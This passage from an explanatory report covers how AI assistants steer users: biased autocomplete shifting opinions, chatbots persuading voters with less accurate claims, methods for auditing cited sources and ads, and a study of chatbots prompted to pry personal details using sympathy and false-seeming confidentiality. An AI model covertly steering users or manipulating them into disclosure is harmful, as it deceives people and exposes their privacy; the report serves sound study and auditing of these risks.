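These participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which users at home can't do, so people probably recognize manipulation less well in ordinary use. The tactics that Shi and colleagues' participants overlooked also resemble normal good service, as do the caveats and flat descriptions in the book experiment. A user who sees only flat descriptions of the other four books has no enthusiastic versions to compare them with, and so can't object to the difference.

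### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

An assistant can also shift opinions by suggesting how to continue a user's sentence, without recommending or arguing anything. In a Science Advances study published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write short essays on disputed issues. Dolan (2026) describes the study's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

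In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing. In a survey afterwards, people who had written with the biased suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who had written unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the extra information can't fully explain the shift.

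About 30% of those with the writing tool accepted none of its words, but their attitudes shifted too, so seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. This result is less secure than the main one because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest, and the first experiment did not record opinions beforehand.

In the second experiment, the researchers addressed that weakness by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. They then assigned them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the position of the model, this time GPT-4, but did not move in the control group. Most people considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the tool had influenced them.

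The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others immediately after they finished, but both groups shifted as much as people who had heard nothing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised", because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

Earlier work gives the finding some support. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and a biased assistant changed both their posts and their answers in a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though its evidence is not strictly causal. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from a set the biased assistant had picked. This would explain why people feel in control. For example,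 someone with mixed feelings about exams can sincerely endorse three arguments in favour of them without ever considering the arguments against.

A different kind of warning, about possible AI errors, has reduced mistakes in an image classification task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether images contained more dark or more light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one type of image. In the second phase of one experiment, participants misclassified those images 24% of the time without information about possible errors and 15% of the time with it. People who worked without AI help misclassified them 6% of the time. A reminder to check is useful in that task because participants can look at the cells again, but a writer who learns that a tool is biased in favour of standardised tests cannot measure how much of their current opinion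 came from it.

These findings cover only opinions reported soon after writing. The Science Advances study included no follow-up weeks later, so the shift may have faded within days, or it could build up with daily use of such a tool.

### Arguing with voters

Political experiments have gone further in measuring how long such effects last. Two large ones appeared in December 2025. In one, published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a shift of two to three points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, about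 a third of which remained a month later.

Because a change in preference on a scale may not change a vote, Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. After the conversation, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. In Canada, the rises were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically has an effect of less than one point. The chatbots appear to have a larger effect, although people may not vote the way they say they will minutes after a conversation.

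*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the other, much larger experiment, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, opinions moved by 9.4 percentage points on average. Combining the most effective choices of model, training and prompt would raise this to an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial shift remained after a month.

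The researchers also varied what made the models persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument to the participant | +0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | +2.3 |
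| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of similar size | +3.5 |

The small effect of personalisation is the most surprising figure, given how much people worry about AI exploiting personal details. The models received participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, gender and party, yet no method of personalising added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

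Personal data may still be useful for steering. A book recommendation has to suit the reader, whereas an argument about rail fares works much the same way on most people. In the book experiment, personalisation was the only promotional tactic significantly associated with choosing a sponsored book. This was only an association; a clean test would give a shopping assistant the user's history in a randomly chosen half of the conversations. The political experiments also gave models far less personal data than months of remembered chats would provide.

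Information did persuade people, but models that gave more of it were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

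The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that produces a lot of evidence quickly also makes more mistakes. Removing the false claims would make the conversation more honest but might not prevent steering, because a one-sided selection of true claims might persuade nearly as well.

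In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models promoting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts. A provider could therefore mislead one group of voters more than another without meaning to.

### Outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that the effects would be as large in ordinary life. Their participants were paid, although they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes when two turns were enough to earn the fee. Few people would choose to debate rail policy with a chatbot at length. Hypothetically, if 5% of voters had such a conversation and it moved them nine points, the average shift across all voters would be less than half a point, and about a fifth of a point a month later. Real campaigns also expose people to opposing messages. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin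 and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, unlike in most political conversations with an assistant. This may have made them more wary or more attentive.

This is a good objection for elections, but it applies less to purchases and everyday questions. Somebody who asks which savings account to open has already started the conversation and wants a recommendation, so a sponsor doesn't need to attract their attention. They may also hear no opposing message. The book experiment is closer to that situation than the political experiments are, but it is uncertain how well people resist steering when their own money is at stake.

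Political conversations with AI may also become more common. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with the public. In that study, AI was more persuasive than expert humans, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. This suggests that chatbots can add to what a skilled canvasser could do, especially since a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time.

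Persuasive assistants can also do good by weakening false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to stay truthful and had it talk to 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. After three rounds of messages, agreement with the false belief had fallen by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with declines among supporters of both parties. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers selected people who held the belief, and some would probably have answered less firmly the second time even without a conversation.

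In the same experiment, some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version reduced the correction by 28%, to 0.86 points, and people who read it wrote more and argued more. Unlike the warning in the writing study, this one weakened the AI's influence, perhaps because it appealed to party loyalty and because participants could see that the chatbot was arguing with them. Because the chatbot was truthful, the warning produced what researchers measuring trust call underreliance, though it might have reduced overreliance in another situation.

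The beneficial cases are a strong argument against treating persuasive ability as harmful in itself. The same three rounds of messages could talk somebody out of a false belief about trade or into a poor savings account, and the measured shift in opinion would look the same. To judge the harm, a tester needs to know whether the user ended up with a truer belief or a better product, and whether the user would object if they learned who had chosen which way to steer them. Salvi and colleagues' second choice is a crude test of whether users would object. None of the experiments shows much about whether people ended up worse off.

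Vargiu and Nai also mention, as a reason for calm, that users can ignore or avoid a source. Competition should discipline providers when users notice steering, since someone who distrusts ChatGPT can open Claude, but users are unlikely to leave over steering they don't notice. More than three quarters of the people whom the book assistant was openly trying to persuade reported no bias, and users of every chat version were more satisfied than users of the search page. Tang and Shin's participants gave some of their best ratings to a chatbot that was advertising to them.

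Disclosure changes this somewhat. Learning about the sponsors made some readers give up their books, and the warnings about political bias made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The threat of losing users can therefore restrain a provider, but only if somebody finds the steering and tells the users.

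## Auditing which sources and ads an assistant shows

Users rarely notice steering on their own, so someone has to test for it. The usual method is a source audit, in which auditors repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions and record which sources it cites and how it describes them. Unlike the experiments on book buyers and voters, an audit measures what an assistant already on the market shows its users. It needs no participants, and a journalist can run a small one with a spreadsheet.

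### From the question to the count

An audit starts with a list of questions, and the choice of questions probably affects the result more than any later choice. They should be questions that real users ask, in their own words. *Synthetic Sources?* (May 2026), an audit by Mowafak Allaham, used 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment. Its abstract appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*.

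Tests run before the US midterm elections of November 2026 show how much the list of questions matters. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, found published error rates from 5.1% to almost 40%. In one test, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the rate was 5.1% for all voter questions but 13.9% for those about voting logistics. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, tailored its questions to ten states, which it picked partly for recent rule changes and past controversies over running elections. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers to its generic English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Picking difficult states is a sensible way to look for errors, but it means the 29% doesn't describe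 an average state.

Next, the auditor holds constant everything else that could change the answer: the app, subscription plan, location, language and date. Each question goes into a fresh chat with memory off. An auditor who wants to know what voters see should use the product voters use, because the way of accessing the model can also affect its answers. NPR's November 2026 report on the nonprofit's test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, gives Claude's error rate on logistics as one in three. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, while the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

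The date of an audit matters because an assistant's sources can change within weeks. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site that one man controls. Werdmuller writes that the site was built to influence chatbots' answers. In the first round of tests, Claude relied on established voter guides from nonprofits. By the second, it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief, which an audit with only one round would have missed.

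The auditor then asks each question several times to even out chance variation. An auditor with time for 200 chats should usually ask 50 questions four times each. If they instead asked one question about savings accounts 200 times, they would get a precise result for that question but learn almost nothing about how the assistant answers questions about mortgages.

For every answer, the auditor saves the full text, the links, and the name and description of any outlet the text mentions. A newspaper that appears in the first sentence has more influence than one in a panel that nobody opens, and counting only links would miss that difference.

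The auditor should write the rule for sorting sources before seeing the answers, and publish it with the results so that readers who disagree with a label can see how it was assigned. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an earlier experiment with NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, is a good model. To identify state media, NPR matched links against databases from several organisations, including the French government and the security firm Recorded Future. To judge answers, it asked whether the opening was direct and accurate, whether the body analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately at any point, and whether the answer reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete fail if it met none, and "muddled" otherwise.

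A scoring rule that combines several faults is harder to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the research company Forum AI found that 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore rest on the company's judgement of bias and sources, and readers would want separate results for each.

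Audit results need a baseline, such as what a search engine shows for the same questions on the same day. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions, based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, to six chatbots and four search engines. The AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned media at rates largely similar to those of the search engines' links. Without that comparison, each citation would have looked like evidence that propagandists had influenced the assistants. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them.

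NPR marked a page of search results as failing only if all the relevant links repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass. Many people would never reach that link, so the comparison may have favored search engines. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That is a fair point about how often users encounter such falsehoods, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison, since the search engines were tested on the same questions.

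Auditors who want to repeat a test later should keep some questions private. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them. An auditor who reran only those queries would think the problem was completely fixed, even if other queries still failed.

### Three measures

An auditor can summarise the recorded citations in three ways:

- Share of answers = answers that cite at least one source of a given class ÷ all answers
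- Over-representation = the class's share of the assistant's citations ÷ its share of the baseline results
- Concentration = citations that go to the few most-cited outlets ÷ all citations

In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers about savings accounts, each with five citations. Forty answers cite at least one comparison site that earns commission from banks, so these sites' share of answers is 40%. They receive 60 of the 500 citations, or 12%, but make up 8% of the search results for the same questions, so they are over-represented by a factor of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. The three most-cited outlets receive 200 of the 500 citations, so concentration is 40%.

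The share of answers that link to a commission site is the easiest figure to explain, but also the easiest to misread, because it rises with the number of links. If every link has a 5% chance of leading to a commission site, an answer with five links has a 23% chance of including one, and an answer with ten has a 40% chance. An assistant that gives ten links per answer therefore has a higher share than one that gives five, even though its sources are no worse and citing more sources is otherwise a good habit.

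Over-representation avoids that problem but depends on the baseline. A factor of 1 means only that the assistant is no worse than the search engine, which may itself be full of paid lists. Concentration needs no baseline or judgement about quality, and it shows heavy reliance on a single source, which the other measures can miss. The Washington Post found the Ballot Brief, a site run by one man, in 22% of ChatGPT's election answers and 75% of Copilot's. That would be worrying even if everything on the site were accurate, because a single mistake or change in his views would spread to most of Copilot's answers.

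### Partisan sites in election answers

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published a source audit in Politico. They asked seven chatbots election questions and checked their sources for partisan sites that pass for local newspapers. For example, American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers could not tell this from the names, and the Juneau Independent, a separate local outlet, made clear that it had no association with The Alaska Independent.

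Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results as percentages. Since 168 answers from seven chatbots makes 24 each, the counts follow:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
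| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

A rough 95% interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the total. For a share p among n answers:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.482 × 0.518 ÷ 168) ≈ 0.039

95% interval = 0.482 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or about 41% to 56%

This formula treats the 168 answers as separate pieces of evidence, and they aren't. NewsGuard presumably asked all seven chatbots the same 24 questions. If hardly anyone except The Alaska Navigator has covered some detail of a Senate race, several chatbots will cite it together, and the seven answers will tell us little more than one would. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

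effective sample = 168 ÷ (1 + 6 × r)

Here 6 is the number of other chatbots that answered the same question, and r measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). If r were 0.3, the 168 answers would carry as much information as 60 independent answers, and the interval would widen to between 36% and 61%. If r were 1, they would carry only as much as 24, one per question, and the interval would run from 28% to 68%. The same correction applies when one chatbot is asked the same question repeatedly.

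The figures for individual chatbots are even less certain. With 24 answers each, the interval is about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok, so those two probably differ. Claude's interval, 31% to 69%, overlaps with both. The order of the chatbots in the middle of the table means very little, and some of the differences could come from how many links each one shows.

None of these intervals accounts for how the questions were chosen. NewsGuard built its prompts around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, so the test probably involved subjects that such sites had covered. The 48.2% is therefore not the chance that an ordinary voter's question would lead to one of these sites. It also needs a baseline, because a search engine might have shown the same voters the same pages.

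The stronger finding is that only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site described a cited site as partisan, which chance can hardly explain. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. A voter who read "according to The Alaska Independent" would reasonably have assumed it was a newspaper.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. This difference may reflect how much the sites published rather than a political slant in the assistants. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, assistants that picked articles at random would have produced about the same ratio.

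NewsGuard has a commercial interest because it sells source ratings, including through a browser extension that costs $4.95 a month. It has also offered its ratings to AI companies since 2023, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that disputes how NewsGuard classifies sources. Finding more partisan sites makes NewsGuard's product look more useful, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the count but a poor reason to dismiss it, since the Juneau Independent had already identified the groups behind the two Alaskan sites. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) also reports for NPR that ChatGPT picked up lookalike local sites of unknown origin in key House races, whereas Google's products avoided promoting them, so search-connected AI can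 evidently avoid such sites.

### Machine-written pages and uncredited newspapers

Allaham's audit covered a different kind of source, AI-written pages, which made up about 16% of the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This is a share of citations, so it isn't comparable with NewsGuard's share of answers. If each answer had six citations, and each citation independently had a 16% chance of being AI-written, about 65% of answers would contain at least one AI-written source.

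Any such estimate depends on how well the auditor can recognise machine-written text. Suppose a detector catches 90% of it but also wrongly flags 5% of what people write. If it flagged 16% of a sample, the true share would be about 13%. AI authorship is weak evidence of steering or even of error, since a bank can use AI to write an accurate page of interest rates. It matters mainly because it makes planting pages easier, as the one-man Ballot Brief shows.

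Allaham also found that the assistants cited a fairly small set of websites repeatedly and many others hardly at all. This makes auditing harder, because a modest sample will reveal the frequently cited sites but will almost certainly miss a planted page that appears only for one narrow question.

Audits of news citations have mostly found that assistants are bad at giving credit. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found this for all eight AI search engines it compared in 2025. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reported that, by one reading of Forum AI's data, ChatGPT was the worst of four assistants at crediting the outlets it drew from. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who instead checked whether cited pages supported the claims in Google's AI Overviews. They found that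 about one in nine factual claims were not supported. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google said that an overview sometimes draws on several pages.

Counting the sources an assistant links to can miss the ones that shaped its answer. If an assistant takes its facts from a newspaper but links to another site that repeats them, the auditor records that site instead of the newspaper.

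### When users ask whom to vote for

An assistant's recommendations can steer people even when none of its sources look suspicious, so auditors also have to record what it advises. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the British Christian charity CARE, describes a BBC Wales test before the election for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Journalists posed as fictional voters and asked five chatbots about the candidates, the voting system and whom to vote for. Some refused to choose at first, but all five eventually answered. CARE also cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, that 13% of eligible voters had sought voting advice from AI at the 2024 general election.

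*Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask for voting advice. This lean isn't necessarily steering, or even bias, because a voter who says climate policy matters most should hear about the greens more often than one who cares only about tax. Auditors could test for bias more fairly by inventing a range of voters, writing down in advance which party's published programme fits each one best, and counting how often the assistant suggests a different party. Shuffling the order of the parties in the question would show whether the chatbot favours whichever is listed first.

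Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI assistants are becoming more accurate and that most voters won't spend hours researching candidates themselves. Those are reasons to let assistants help voters, but Velez would still rather have the assistants rely on a curated, verified database than on the whole internet, and thinks current ones probably benefit more vocal candidates. An audit could therefore show a less vocal candidate doing badly even if nobody had tried to hurt their chances.

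### Who sees the ads

Auditing ads is slightly different because the main variable is the user. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of this kind, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. Three of them discussed it in October for the Brookings Institution, a think tank (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). The team used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial or ethnic groups. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly three ads per 100 conversations.

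Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. This compounds, so over a gap of $50,000 the richer account's odds would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the poorer account's. Because 0.98 is rounded, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, which would put that figure between 28% and 47%.

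The result is less certain than the huge number of conversations makes it look. Income varied only between accounts, so the evidence on income comes from 91 accounts, much as NewsGuard's evidence comes from 24 questions. The researchers found no significant relationship with race but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

The study can't explain the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted particular places, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* lists rough location and device among the factors that determine which ad appears, and location alone could indicate a good deal about income. The gap may well be wider among real users, because people with more money can buy a plan without ads.

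The topic makes an even bigger difference. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) covers US desktop users that September. The gap between this 47% and the earlier three per 100 doesn't show that advertising grew fifteenfold, because the subjects, accounts and months all differed. The August study also describes only an early stage of OpenAI's ad business.

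Lurie and colleagues found that ads mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product and were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text. This supports one of OpenAI's promises but does not show whether ads influence answers.

### What test accounts miss

Auditors like fresh accounts because they have no history, but such accounts can miss steering that depends on the user, even if they get the same answer every time. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project in which Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying the answers voters get. The researchers said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systemic bias.

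Auditors can give test accounts an invented history. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often conceal that such accounts are fake, because their results would be less meaningful if the platform treated the accounts differently. This concealment can put researchers at legal risk under laws written for fraudsters. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that outside auditors see little of how a system works and struggle to build a representative sample.

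Auditors can study real use through conversations that people donate. European data protection law lets people obtain their own ChatGPT histories, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses histories from 300 volunteers who had each held at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. But people willing to share months of chats may not be typical users, and the chats can identify them even without a name attached.

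A browser extension collects less history but more context. *Join the study*, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, asks volunteers to install one for ten days. The extension records their browsing and copies pages from Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. Researchers could therefore compare the sources the same person saw in search and in chat, which is close to an ideal baseline.

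| Method | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Two accounts can differ in a single detail, so the auditor can identify a cause | Invented histories and questions |
| Donated histories | Real questions and answers over months | Volunteers may be unusual, and pages that the assistant read but didn't cite may be missing |
| Browser extension | Captures the screen, including search results | Short period, and no view of the phone app |
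| Provider logs | Could cover all users, the rewritten searches and the uncited pages | Outsiders need the provider's cooperation or a legal right |

Combining methods can fill some of these gaps. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) audited advertising on TikTok using 24 automated accounts that imitated patterns in data donated by real users. The price of the device stood in for income. The researchers first used 32 other accounts to learn how scrolling, liking, commenting and sharing affected the number of ads, so that they would not mistake an effect of behaviour for an effect of income. An auditor of assistants could likewise build a memory from donated chats, copy it to two accounts, change one remembered fact in one of them, and ask both about savings.

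Only provider logs would reliably reveal sources that an assistant used without citing, and outsiders seldom get them. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, on German state elections in 2024, credits the group's research with substantially improving Microsoft Copilot's safeguards in German, but reports that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots. Even complete logs would show only what the system did. To learn why someone designed it that way, an investigator needs internal messages, contracts or the history of changes to the system prompt.

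### How a skewed result can arise innocently

A provider that treats every source alike can still fail an audit. Suppose a search about a local election returns ten pages, eight from newspapers and two from partisan sites. Five of the newspapers block the assistant's crawler, perhaps because they want payment for their articles, so the assistant can read only three newspapers and the two partisan sites. If it cites all five, partisan sites make up 40% of its citations, compared with 20% of the search results, and are over-represented by a factor of 2.

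An auditor can check this explanation because websites usually list their rules for crawlers in a public file. With the five blocked newspapers removed, the baseline also has two partisan sites out of five, so the factor drops to 1. If the factor had stayed at 2, blocked crawlers could not have been the reason.

The newsletter Anchor Change points to other decisions that companies make without elections in mind, including contracts with publishers and licences for live data. Some deliberate choices also help users. OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to get registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a voting-information organisation, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. An auditor would see a sharp rise in source concentration, even though the arrangement would make voters more likely to go to the right polling place on the right day.

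## Judging the cost to privacy

The logs that would help an auditor most also contain many things people would not want to share with one. People tell assistants about debts, symptoms and failing marriages, partly because they trust the assistants and partly because giving more detail gets them better advice. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who calls this an "illusion of privacy", since people confide in what feels like a neutral listener while a company receives the information.

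When people trust an assistant, they can end up telling it more, which makes its advice fit better and increases their trust. The same details could help anyone who wants to steer them, by indicating what to offer and when. The evidence that personal details make steering more effective is mixed. They added very little to political persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but people in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment chose sponsored options more often when the pitches were personalised. The use of personal details to choose which ad to show is better documented, because OpenAI describes it.

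### Chatbots instructed to pry

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) reports a test of how much a chatbot can get people to disclose. The team, based mainly at King's College London, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of four sets of instructions with one of three open-weight models. The benign chatbots had an ordinary system prompt. The direct ones asked for personal information at every turn, and the "user-benefits" ones helped with the user's request before asking. The "reciprocal" ones also helped first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

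Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and they learned the real purpose only afterwards. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. The researchers also checked a sample of people who admitted giving false information against the recruitment site's records, where possible, and confirmed 40 cases.

| Chatbot | Personal information disclosed | Trust | Confirmed cases of false information |
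|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Very little | Baseline | 3 |
| Direct | Most, about level with user-benefits | Lower | 16 |
| User-benefits | Most, about level with direct | Lower | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than those two, more than benign | No different from baseline | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner", but that holds only if truthful answers and unsuspicious users matter more than how much people disclose. They probably do for steering, since a false age or home town is useless and a suspicious user may leave. The three prying chatbots asked for personal data about equally often, so the number of requests doesn't explain why people lied less to the reciprocal one. One person who talked to a direct chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated", while nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version.

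People who distrusted the blunt chatbots still told them a lot, though some of it was false, which complicates the idea that trust leads to disclosure. The experiment varied how the chatbot asked, not how much people trusted it, so it can't isolate the effect of trust. Conversation does seem to increase disclosure, however. When the researchers offered people a voluntary form before the chat, promising a more personalised experience, only 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a prying chatbot.

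Most of what people disclosed was fairly mild, such as age, hobbies and country, and they mentioned health or income less often. The models, versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, are now old. The largest collected the most information, so newer ones may be better at this. The experiment doesn't show that any major provider gives its assistant such instructions, but people outside those companies can write them too. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's store alone offered more than three million custom chatbots. A chatbot that followed such instructions carefully would be hard to catch, because "How long have you had this pain?" is also a useful question from an honest assistant.

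### Where a health worry goes

Suppose a user in the United States uses ChatGPT's free plan with memory and ad personalisation turned on. They tell it that they have slept badly for a month and are worried about their heart.

OpenAI receives the message along with the user's IP address, device details and general location, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). A person may read the message too. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes Project Lily, in which contractors read real users' prompts. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, so no ad should appear and advertisers should learn nothing at this stage.

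Tracking companies might learn what users tell some assistants. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports on a study by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute. A chat title such as "Poor sleep and heart worries" would reveal a user's health worries even without the rest of the chat. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active, although an active service doesn't necessarily receive anything about a conversation.

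ChatGPT may then save a memory that the user sleeps badly. OpenAI is still the only one that knows this, but the information now outlasts the conversation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select ads.

An assistant can also infer things that users never mention. OpenAI already predicts users' ages from signals such as the times of day they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. It does so partly to keep ads away from children, which is a good reason, but the method shows how much ordinary use can reveal. Zhan and colleagues cite an older study that used GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3 to infer people's location, income, age and sex. Today's models are presumably better at it. The chatbots in Tang and Shin's ad experiment and in the flight-booking tests acted on such guesses.

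OpenAI says in its disclosures for US states that it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". That would rule out deducing a heart condition from the chat to sell something. But many commercially useful traits, such as being about to move house, aren't legally sensitive, and it is debatable whether "sleeps badly" is.

A week later, the user asks for help choosing a mattress. This is a shopping question, so an ad can appear. OpenAI's rule on health conversations is unclear about whether a sleep problem remembered from one of them can influence that ad.

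The mattress company can also use its own data to help select who sees its ad. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. They can then limit a campaign to people on the list, exclude those people, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. Cox, who ran two ads in ChatGPT to learn how the targeting worked, thinks most users don't know this is possible. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list and doesn't show who matched, which makes it hard to single anyone out. But OpenAI itself learns from each match that a user is on the company's list. It says it usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, but it has to keep the matched audience longer for a campaign to use it.

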